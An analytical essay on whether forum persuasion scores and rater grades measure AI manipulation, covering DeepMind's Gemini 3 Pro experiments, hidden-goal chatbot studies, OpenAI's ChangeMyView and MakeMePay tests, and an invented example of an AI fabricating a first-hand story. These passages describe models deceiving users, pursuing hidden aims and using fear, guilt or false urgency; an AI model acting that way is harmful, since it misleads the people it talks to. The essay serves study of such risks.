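The researchers used a list of 19 basic values, such as achievement and concern for others, and had a language model judge which ones each person supported or opposed in a conversation. They measured the distance between two people as their average disagreement across the values both had mentioned. If both mentioned the same three values and disagreed about one, the distance was a third.

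Disagreement between the original post and the commenter's first reply had no significant association with deltas. But pairs who disagreed more about values by the end of the conversation were less likely to have reached a delta. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement was associated with about 32% lower odds.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this as commenters learning what the poster cares about and framing their arguments to fit. The bus poster may want free travel because they care about people on low incomes. A commenter who learns this might stop talking about the city's budget and point out that cleaners on night shifts depend on the late buses.

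However, the final measure includes what both people wrote. A poster who has just been persuaded may well repeat the commenter's values, so the agreement could result from persuasion. Conversations that earned deltas were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments compared with 2.6. The researchers chose not to adjust for length because they thought it might be part of how agreement develops.

A second test avoids the problem by using the values that commenters had expressed in other threads. People whose usual values were closer to the poster's won more often, but the effect was small: the odds of winning were about 8% lower for each standard deviation of distance. Closeness of values also did not distinguish people who had earned three or more deltas from people who had earned none.

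Posters show some sign of affinity with the people they reward, but not enough to suggest that deltas go mainly to like-minded people. An appeal to shared values can also be a good reason to change one's mind. For example, the late buses matter to someone who cares about night-shift workers.

### How much change one delta can cover

Courtesy has the most room to operate when the change is small. The three outcomes that Freeborn and colleagues distinguish are easy to see in the bus example:

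- *Reversal:* the poster decides that buses shouldn't be free after all.
- *Modification:* the poster now thinks that only children should travel free.
- *Concession:* the poster agrees that losing evening services would be a real cost, but still wants free buses.

A reversal is hard to explain as politeness, since the poster has to disown their own post. A concession by the poster (as distinct from concession as a tactic commenters use) is much easier to explain that way, because polite people say "good point" to someone they still disagree with.

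Freeborn and colleagues don't report how many deltas fall into each group, but the figures in Manzoor's talk allow a rough inference. Posters gave 36,187 deltas across 21,576 posts that had at least one, or about 1.7 per post. A poster can reverse the same view only once, so although some may have credited two people for a single reversal, many of these deltas must have marked smaller changes.

This also complicates comparisons with AI judges. Chen and colleagues asked language models to predict deltas, and told them that a delta meant "a total shift or a substantial adjustment" of the original view. The forum requires only some change of view. A model that followed its instructions would therefore predict too few deltas, even if it accurately estimated how much each poster's view had changed.

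### Separating courtesy from conviction

Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the social view. In *The language of opinion change on social media*, only about 7% of the comments that posters answered earned a delta, so posters evidently have no trouble replying to people without rewarding them. Personal stories don't seem to help much either. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, cite two earlier studies of the forum in which telling a story had no strong association with success. If posters mostly rewarded people they had warmed to, one might expect stories to work better.

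A weaker version, in which courtesy leads a partly persuaded poster to award a delta, fits the evidence reasonably well. The view that courteous arguments are more convincing also fits. The studies described so far can't be used to distinguish between the two because they all measure success by the delta. Knowing which forums people commented in afterwards doesn't help much either.

Before-and-after ratings of posters' beliefs, hidden from everyone else on the forum, would help test this view. Suppose the ratings moved by at least 10 points for 70 out of 100 posters who gave a delta, compared with 15 out of 100 who didn't. Deltas would then be a useful measure of belief change, though they would somewhat overstate it. If the figures were 30 and 25, posters would probably be giving most deltas out of politeness.

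The second rating should come before the poster replies in public. Someone who gives a delta out of politeness still has to explain why they changed their mind, and writing the explanation may convince them that they did. Private ratings are also subject to demand effects, but the commenters wouldn't see the ratings.

Researchers could also ask posters a month later to restate their view in their own words. Readers who didn't know which posters had given deltas could then judge whether each view had changed. Some posters will have forgotten the discussion or heard new arguments by then, so the comparison with posters who didn't give a delta would matter here too.

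The most direct test would vary only the courtesy. Researchers could write two versions of each reply, with the same argument but with or without a gracious opening, and choose at random which one a consenting poster sees. The opening could not include a concession like the one about salaries, because that would also change the argument. If the gracious version earned more deltas but moved the private ratings no further than the plain one, the extra deltas would be social performance. If it also moved the ratings further, courtesy would be helping to persuade people.

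## The view that persuasion scores do not capture manipulation

Even if researchers ran those tests and found that deltas measure belief change well, a delta wouldn't show how the commenter changed someone's mind. Whether the commenter manipulated that person depends largely on how they did it.

The poster who wants free buses might get two more replies. One commenter quotes the transport budget accurately and shows that fares pay for the evening service. The other writes, "I'm a night nurse. My city made its buses free and then cut the last two services, so I walked home in the dark for a year." This commenter made up both the nurse and the city. The poster, who hadn't thought about late buses, gives each commenter a delta with much the same explanation.

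Suppose a real nurse had written those exact words, and they were true. The poster would have had the same reasons to give a delta. Because the text is the same, outside readers would have given the same grade and the software would have made the same prediction. More threads or better graders wouldn't help, since the honest and dishonest replies differ only in facts about the writer, which none of the three scores takes into account.

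### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. To see where their accounts differ, suppose a taxi company wants to stop a free-bus scheme and has an AI model write the nurse's reply.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence. Building on this work in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as pursuing an undisclosed aim that the other person hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The nurse's reply fits this description because the poster knows that commenters are trying to change their mind but doesn't know about the taxi company. A difficulty is that the description also seems to cover the company posting accurate budget figures under an ordinary username. The company's aim is just as hidden, but the poster can check the figures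 and draw a sound conclusion from them.

Another account, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Robert Noggle, is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising well but fits the nurse's reply less well, because the poster does reason about what the nurse wrote. If free fares made a city lose its late buses, that would be a good reason to think again, so the poster is reasoning well from a false premise. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) takes a different idea from Noggle, that manipulation puts people into a "faulty mental state". A false belief about a nurse is presumably a faulty mental state, so the reply does count as manipulation on this version.

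The reply exploits a weakness if the poster had mentioned being afraid to walk home at night and the model chose the story for that reason. If the model would have told anyone the same story, it relies only on people's ordinary trust in first-hand accounts. That trust is hardly a weakness, because people couldn't learn much from each other without it.

Shen and colleagues treat manipulation as a matter of degree and don't require it to have all of these features. This seems sensible, because an account based on only one feature would either exclude some plain lies or include some honest arguments.

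On any of these accounts, whether a reply is manipulative doesn't depend on whether it changes the poster's view of buses. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate *process harm*, the damage done by interfering with someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. A delta is at best evidence of an outcome, and doesn't show whether that outcome was harmful.

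### Whether the method matters for safety

Someone worried about AI risk might not care about these distinctions. If a model can talk millions of people out of getting a vaccine, the damage is the same whether it used lies or careful arguments.

How a model persuades still matters for predicting what else it could do. Honest persuasion works only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny, so it should usually work better for true conclusions than for false ones. Lies can support either kind of conclusion. The taxi company could just as easily have argued for free buses by inventing a nurse who lost her job because she couldn't afford the fare. So a model that wins with accurate facts may lose much of its advantage when asked to defend a falsehood, whereas a model that wins with invented evidence may not.

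(The limit on honest persuasion is a loose one, because people can mislead with facts that are all true. A commenter might list every city that cut its late buses after dropping fares and leave out those that added more.)

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tried to measure method and success separately. Their study, published in March 2026, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered one of three subjects:

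- *Public policy:* a national issue, such as whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places.
- *Finance:* how to divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one.
- *Health:* which of two supplements to choose, where the more effective one had a higher risk of side effects.

People first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against facial recognition, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or make up facts. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

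Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to talk to an adviser and stake a bonus on the split they had chosen. In health, they could ask to talk to an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

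The researchers recorded a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favoured. For people who started on that side or exactly at the midpoint, the researchers looked instead for a strengthened view, which meant moving at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

They compared the groups using odds ratios. On public policy, for example, 174 people flipped after reading the cards and 379 didn't, so the odds of flipping were 0.46. For the model with only a hidden goal, the odds were 232 to 276, or 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference.

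In each cell below, the first figure is for the model instructed to use manipulative tactics and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal. Italics mark results statistically compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | *1.04* / 0.73 |
| Flipped view | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / *0.79* |
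| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | *1.20* / *1.16* | *1.07* / *1.05* |
| Gave up or staked money | *1.25* / *1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | *1.16* / *1.02* |

In policy and finance, both models changed people's views more often than the cards did. They had less effect on what people did, although more people signed petitions and more staked their bonus.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of manipulation. Chatting differs from reading cards in many ways, and people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them. A model that argued openly for the same side would have been a better comparison, but the study didn't include one. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because both the honest and the manipulative parts of a conversation could have contributed to it.

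### How often the model used tactics, and how well they worked

The researchers also had another language model check the replies on public policy for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, sowing doubt about other people or institutions, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

The model instructed to use manipulative tactics used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a hidden goal. But it was not significantly more successful. Roughly 49% of the people who could flip did so after talking to it, compared with 46% after talking to the other model.

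People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or sowed doubt about others. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. Appeals to fear may backfire, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

Manipulative tactics may still be useful, for two reasons. First, the checking was imperfect. The language model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human labellers only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones. Second, the instructions seemed to help in the health experiments, where about 55% of people flipped when the model had them, compared with 41% when it had only a hidden goal. The researchers didn't count tactics in the health conversations, so it's unclear whether the tactics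 themselves made the difference.

When it announced the study, Google DeepMind (2026) argued that measuring both tactics and success would help it build better safeguards. The results support this, because neither measure predicted the other well.

### How Google's framework treats manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still includes harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities would let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow.

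Google describes this threshold as exploratory. For some other risks, including biological weapons, its framework also has a lower level at which the company starts to take precautions, but it has no such level for manipulation. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach the threshold, partly because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society could defend itself.

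The threshold mentions manipulative capabilities, but a model has to change beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale to reach it. Google explained in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the framework focuses on outcome harms because it is concerned with capabilities. Persuasion scores are therefore more relevant to Google's threshold than to the philosophical definitions, although a delta would cover only beliefs, and only on a forum. Google still applies the threshold to new models, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation.

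### Hidden aims in financial and emotional advice

Both models in the DeepMind study had a hidden goal, so their similar results can't show that hiding a goal makes no difference. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) compared chatbots with and without a hidden goal.

In the experiment, 233 people faced either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker might cost less at first but require a subscription that eventually took the buyer over budget. People rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

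The neutral chatbot tried to help. The second chatbot had a hidden target. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
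|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden target and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(In the paper's abstract, the first two financial figures are 35.8% and 62.3%, which would still be a large difference.)

The list of tactics didn't increase the number of harmful choices, but it may have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial group, 29% of the people who talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden target. Even so, at least three-quarters of users found each of the manipulative chatbots helpful.

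Sabour and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. The chatbot without the list also had the user's personality traits and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. A model that learned about flattery and false urgency in training may not need a list. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by trusting the chatbot.

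The result still counts against using forum scores to measure manipulation. These people wanted help, and the chatbot could steer them by recommending one product warmly and saying little about another. They hadn't stated a view and invited others to argue against it, as people do on ChangeMyView. A model might be good at this kind of steering even if it rarely won an argument there.

### Whether detected manipulation predicts belief change

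Shen and colleagues tested the link between tactics and belief change more directly. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each chose an everyday question such as "Should I start investing?" Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high, then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

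The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In two of these, the incentive was harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, and in the other two it was meant to benefit the user. The last two versions had no hidden incentive. Within each pair, only one version could draw on the user's personal profile.

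Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to apply several existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and compared the results with how far each person's rating had moved. Eight of the nine measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been, had a correlation of 0.14.

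People didn't change their views more in conversations that the detectors labelled manipulative than in other conversations. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can use manipulative language without success, and can subtly steer someone without setting off a detector.

Measurement problems could also explain the near-zero correlations. The detectors may be inaccurate, and people may put a slider in slightly different places even when their opinion hasn't changed. The main measure also ignored direction, so someone who was put off by a sales pitch and moved 20 points away from its position counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. The correlations are therefore good evidence that these detectors can't replace a measure of belief change, but weak evidence that manipulation doesn't work.

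The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the user's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes in rating were moderate, between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were off by an average of 14 points, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between users. Giving the models the users' demographics and personality scores made little difference.

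Even this modest success may overstate how well the models understood persuasion, because they were also given each person's starting rating and replies. The starting rating limits how far a person can move, since someone who starts at 95 can't go up by more than 5 points. The replies might include statements like "you've convinced me".

### Persuasive skill as an ingredient of manipulation

A defender of forum scores can accept all of this and still think the scores are relevant to risk. A con artist who can't hold a conversation or sense what a victim wants will rarely succeed, and the same is probably true of a model. The nurse's story worked because it was about late buses, which the poster had overlooked, and the honest commenter had to find that point too. If a model is good at finding such points, someone can also instruct it to add a lie.

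This argument seems right, but limited. Shen and colleagues' results support it slightly, since the only measure related to belief change was a rating of persuasiveness, and most of the chatbots in their study had hidden aims. But the correlation was small (0.14), and a rating of a whole private conversation is quite different from a forum score.

A high score is stronger evidence of manipulation capability when it comes from skills that also help dishonest persuaders. Working out what a stranger cares about helps honest and dishonest persuaders alike, but knowing many accurate facts about transport budgets is less useful for defending a false claim. Researchers could check this by assigning a model to argue for conclusions they know to be false and measuring how much of its advantage remains. They could also fact-check the winning replies. If two models each earned deltas for 10 of 100 replies,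 but half of the second model's winning replies relied on invented experiences like those in the Zurich experiment, their scores would be equal despite this important difference.

The model must also be willing to manipulate people, or someone must be able to make it do so. Skill and willingness can change separately. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. When asked to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had since improved, while Google's had become worse. A safer result on this test doesn't mean a model has lost any skill, and the first paper warns that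 people can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards.

Finally, a deceptive model could do better in a private chat than its forum score suggests, because there are no other commenters to question its story, for example by asking the nurse which city she lives in.

Inferring manipulation capability from persuasion scores is safest when researchers compare two versions of a model under the same instructions, and the newer one earns more deltas without making more false claims. The newer version has probably become better at finding what persuades people, which a manipulator could use. A high score on its own is weaker evidence, because it might mostly reflect well-researched arguments.

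### Why a low score gives little reassurance

Open debate tests only some of the abilities a manipulator could use. A model might argue badly but be patient, flattering and always available, which could matter more to a lonely user than the quality of its reasoning. It might also be good at making a bad option look convenient, as the chatbots in Sabour and colleagues' study were.

A model can also do badly in one setting and well in another. In the DeepMind experiments, Gemini 3 Pro with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at changing people's choice of supplement, and may have been slightly worse. With the same kind of hidden goal in the finance experiments, it had about three times the cards' odds of changing which fund people preferred. If the researchers had tested only health, the model would have looked harmless. The health and finance settings resemble each other more than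 either resembles a debate forum.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may partly explain the weak health results. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in those conversations, which would be consistent with cautious answers. If so, the low score would reflect the safety training, and the model might be much more persuasive if someone managed to remove the effects of that training.

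A hypothetical calculation shows how little a low score might reduce the estimated risk. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, meaning it could manipulate people on a large scale, and that 60% of dangerous models would score highly in open debate, compared with 30% of the others. A high score would raise the chance that a particular model is dangerous from 20% to 33%, while a low score would reduce it only to about 13%. The 13% figure depends mostly on how many dangerous models are poor debaters. If nearly all dangerous models debated well, a low score would be much more reassuring, but the experiments with hidden aims give little reason to assume that.

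## Whether outside raters can tell what would persuade someone

That calculation assumed that the scores came from real debates. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, which contributed to o1's "medium" rating for persuasion, outsiders graded replies to old posts. The original posters took no part, so nobody knows whether the models' replies would have changed their minds. The grades are evidence about persuasion only if outsiders can judge what would persuade someone else.

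### How OpenAI ran the test

OpenAI described the procedure in its December 2024 system card, or safety report, for o1. The company first collected posts from the forum. In the card's example, a poster thinks guests should take their shoes off by default, because shoes carry dirt and hosts find it awkward to ask.

OpenAI then collected human replies and prompted its models to write their own. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using OpenAI's rubric. OpenAI gathered 3,000 evaluations. It reported that a reply from GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini or o1 had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of getting a higher grade than a human reply. It treated a chance above 95% as clearly superhuman.

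The card doesn't reproduce the rubric, describe the evaluators, or mention whether they knew which replies came from a model. The evaluators' own opinions could strongly affect their grades. For example, someone who already thinks it's rude to ask guests to remove their shoes might give a high grade to an argument that the poster has heard many times and rejected.

The card is also unclear about how the human replies were chosen. The procedure refers to "existing persuasive human responses", but the definition of the score refers to "a randomly selected human response". Perhaps OpenAI drew replies at random from a pool that had all earned deltas. In that case, the evaluators usually preferred the models' replies to ones that had worked. But even the much older GPT-3.5 tied with the human replies, scoring 50.2% in the OpenAI card for o1-preview, published that September. It would be surprising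 if GPT-3.5's average reply was as good at changing minds as replies that had all succeeded. A more likely explanation would be that the evaluators couldn't tell what had made those replies succeed.

If OpenAI instead drew from all human replies, most of those replies had probably failed to change anyone's mind. In the Zurich researchers' human baseline, only 2.7% of direct replies led to a delta. Against a similar pool, a model could lose to every reply that had changed someone's mind and still score 97%.

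### What an 80% score means

OpenAI's percentile is a probability, so it doesn't directly show how far apart the grades were. We can work out the gap that a score of 80% implies if we assume that the grades for human and AI replies both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation (a measure of how widely grades spread around their average).

1. Take one AI grade and one human grade at random and subtract the second from the first. These differences also follow a bell curve, but their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times as large, because both grades vary.
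2. For the difference to be positive 80% of the time, its average has to be 0.84 of its own standard deviations above zero.
3. The gap between the two averages is therefore 0.84 × 1.41, or about 1.19 standard deviations of the original grades.

The score is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

| Score | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Human replies that the average AI reply would outgrade |
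|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 88% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 97% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 99% |

The 95% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the average AI reply would have to be graded higher than 99% of human replies. It might even be impossible to meet. If grades followed a bell curve and human replies averaged 3 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, an AI would need an average of about 5.1, which is above the maximum grade. Real grades can't follow a bell curve exactly because the scale has limits. A model's failure to reach 95% may therefore partly reflect the five-point scale.

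With the same human grades, a score of 80% would correspond to an AI average of about 4.1. Suppose 1,000 posters read a typical human reply, another 1,000 read a typical AI reply, and ten in each group changed their minds. The score would still be 80%, because the calculation doesn't use the number of people persuaded. It would also be 80% if the AI replies had persuaded none of the posters or 300 of them.

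Ties create another ambiguity, because evaluators had only a few grades to choose from. Suppose human and AI replies each got grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of cases. The two would tie 26% of the time, and the AI reply would get the higher grade only 37% of the time. If OpenAI counted each tie as half a win, the score would be 50%, but under its stated definition it would be 37%. The card doesn't state which method it used, or whether it averaged several people's grades first.

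The score compares replies, not people, so the Ars Technica headline "Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users" doesn't follow from it.

OpenAI's summary is also hard to reconcile with the result. It described o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human ones, although evaluators would have preferred o1's reply in at least four out of five random pairs. It also said that o1 didn't outperform top human writers. That claim seems to rest on o1 scoring below the 95% line, since the card doesn't describe a separate comparison with skilled writers.

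### How stable the scores were

The September card gives exact scores for several models:

| Model | Score, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| o1-preview, before safety training | 75.7% |
| o1-preview, after safety training | 81.8% |

Three months later, OpenAI put o1-mini in the same 80 to 90% range as the other models. It warned that results might differ slightly between the cards because it had tested a newer GPT-4o and the final o1-preview, but this doesn't explain o1-mini's rise. Ars Technica gives 77% for o1-mini and 38% for GPT-3.5. A tougher set of human replies would have lowered both models' scores, so it can't fully explain why one rose and the other fell. OpenAI may have changed the evaluators, the rubric or the prompts. Whatever the reason, differences of a few points between models don't mean much.

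OpenAI did offer some evidence that the scores were robust. In another test, people read two short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one. The finished version of o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4o in both tests. This suggests that evaluators agree with each other to some extent, but they could still be wrong about what persuades people, because both tests relied on bystanders, who might share a preference for fluent, well-organised writing.

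A more worrying comparison is with MakeMePay, OpenAI's simulated con game in which GPT-4o plays the victim. Safety training reduced the share of conversations in which o1-preview got a payment from 25.8% to 11.6%, mainly because the model refused to take part more often. Yet its ChangeMyView score was about six points higher after safety training. Neither result is wrong, since a model can become less willing to cheat people while writing better arguments. But anyone using the ChangeMyView score to measure danger would have concluded that safety training made the model slightly more dangerous.

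### Whether people can judge persuasiveness

Health campaigns face a similar problem. Before paying to run an advertisement against smoking, for example, researchers may show several drafts to a small group and ask how convincing each one is. Researchers call this rating *perceived effectiveness* and the change the advertisement produces *actual effectiveness*.

Some evidence supports using these ratings. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. One measure therefore accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other. The correlation also seemed to depend on other features of the studies, although which features mattered changed with the method of analysis.

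A correlation like this could also arise because people rate a message as convincing when they already agree with it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested both explanations, starting with two datasets, from 202 and 204 people, on messages that appeal to fear. Statistical models in which perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion fitted the data better than models of the reverse. But these data came from a single point in time, so it is difficult to establish which came first.

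A more basic difficulty is that a correlation between *people's* ratings and attitudes doesn't show that the ratings put *messages* in the right order. Suppose three people see each of two advertisements:

| | Ratings out of 5 | Change in attitude, in points | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Advertisement B | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 5 |

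For each advertisement, the people who gave higher ratings changed their attitudes more. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and attitude change is still positive, at about 0.27. But B is much more persuasive even though A has the higher average rating, so a campaign that chose based on the ratings would have picked the wrong advertisement.

OpenAI's score compares one group of texts with another, so it needs ratings that put texts in the right order. The correlation of 0.41 is therefore weaker support for the test than it looks. OpenAI's evaluators also had a harder task than people who rate an advertisement aimed at them, because they had to guess how a reply would affect a stranger whose view they might not share.

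Real differences in persuasiveness between messages may also be too small for raters to spot. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. Some choices had statistically significant effects, but the average effects were small. An AI reply can differ from a human one in more than its form, for instance by including a fact that the poster didn't know, so larger differences are possible. But a gap of 1.19 standard deviations in grades doesn't necessarily mean a similar gap in persuasion.

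The grades still have some value. They are much easier to collect than evidence of real changes of mind, and an incoherent reply would presumably get a low grade and persuade nobody. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o probably reflects better arguments. But the grades are less useful for deciding which of two competent replies would change a particular person's mind, which was the more important question for models this capable.

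OpenAI could have checked the evaluators with fairly little effort. The forum's records show which human replies earned deltas, so evaluators could have graded a winning and a losing reply to the same post without being told which was which. If they graded the winning reply higher in 75% of pairs, they would have shown some sense of what posters find convincing. If they did so in only 52%, their high grades for an AI's replies would be weak evidence that the AI can persuade posters. The December card doesn't report a check of this kind.

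### Language models as judges

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in August 2026 with language models as the judges. They gave eight models the two replies from each of their 3,016 pairs, one at a time. In the main version, they told each model to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They then compared these decisions with the deltas.

The study's measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Exactly half of the replies had won a delta, so a model that guessed would agree with the posters 50% of the time. A model that agreed 59% of the time would have a kappa of (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.18.

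This is about how well the best model did. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means the models were right about 54 to 59% of the time.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the easiest to persuade and GLM-4.7, from a Chinese developer, was among the hardest. The published error rates imply the following:

| Model | Winning replies that the model accepted | Losing replies that the model accepted |
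|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% |

These judgements would be even less useful on the forum, where most replies fail. Suppose 27 of 1,000 direct replies had won a delta, as in the Zurich baseline. At the rates in the table, Gemini would accept about 23 of those 27 replies, but also roughly 730 of the 973 that hadn't won one. A reply it accepted would have about a 3% chance of having won a delta, compared with 2.7% for a reply picked at random.

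The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters. This could mislead a researcher who uses several models as judges, because their agreement would make the results look reliable even when they were wrong.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models, like the posters, favoured longer replies and replies with links. But the models were less likely to accept a reply whose vocabulary differed from the original post's (odds ratio 0.91), whereas posters favoured new vocabulary. If people change their minds because of points they hadn't considered, this is a serious flaw in a judge of persuasion. In the bus example, a model might prefer a long reply about fares to the short one about late buses. The models also gave less weight than posters to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

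All eight models accepted fewer replies when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, which is closer to what OpenAI's evaluators did. This framing may correct a model that accepts almost everything, but it would make one like GLM-4.7 miss even more of the replies that worked.

The study has two limitations as evidence about raters. It treats the delta as the correct answer, so if posters sometimes give deltas out of courtesy, or withhold them after changing their minds, even a perfect judge of persuasion would sometimes be marked wrong. The low agreement also doesn't show that human evaluators would do equally badly. People might be better at imagining how someone would react to an argument, or they might share the models' preferences. The results are a good reason to check models before replacing human evaluators with them, but only a weak reason to distrust OpenAI's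 evaluators.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the score

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, still included the ChangeMyView test and reported another score of 80 to 90%. The February 2025 card for GPT-4.5 left the test out. In it, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because the real risks go beyond persuasive writing and also depend on how people personalise the content, distribute it widely and present it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had detected often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". A stranger who grades a single reply can't measure either.

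The GPT-4.5 system card still included two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, both with GPT-4o as the target. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get the target to say a secret codeword without making the target suspicious. These tests at least record whether the target did what the persuader wanted, though the target isn't a person.

The two games also ranked the models differently. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations, more than any other model, often by asking for only two or three dollars out of a possible hundred. But deep research, an OpenAI research agent tested without web browsing, collected the most money, 21% of the total available. In the codeword game, where a model tries to steer a conversation towards a codeword, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, while deep research succeeded 24% of the time and did worse than GPT-4o. If two games with the same target can rank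 models so differently, a single score for manipulation may not make sense.

OpenAI still rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion. Seven weeks later it dropped the category from its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible:* there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- *Measurable:* tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
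- *Severe:* the harm could include death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new:* the same outcome wasn't possible with the tools available before frontier AI, for instance in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to reverse it.

According to OpenAI, persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, and many need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its definition of severe harm in particular, but didn't go through the five criteria one by one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: the Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

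The fifth criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Propaganda usually works slowly, so other people have time to respond, although an election result would be hard to reverse. The ChangeMyView score also falls well short of the second criterion, because nobody had shown that it tracked any severe harm.

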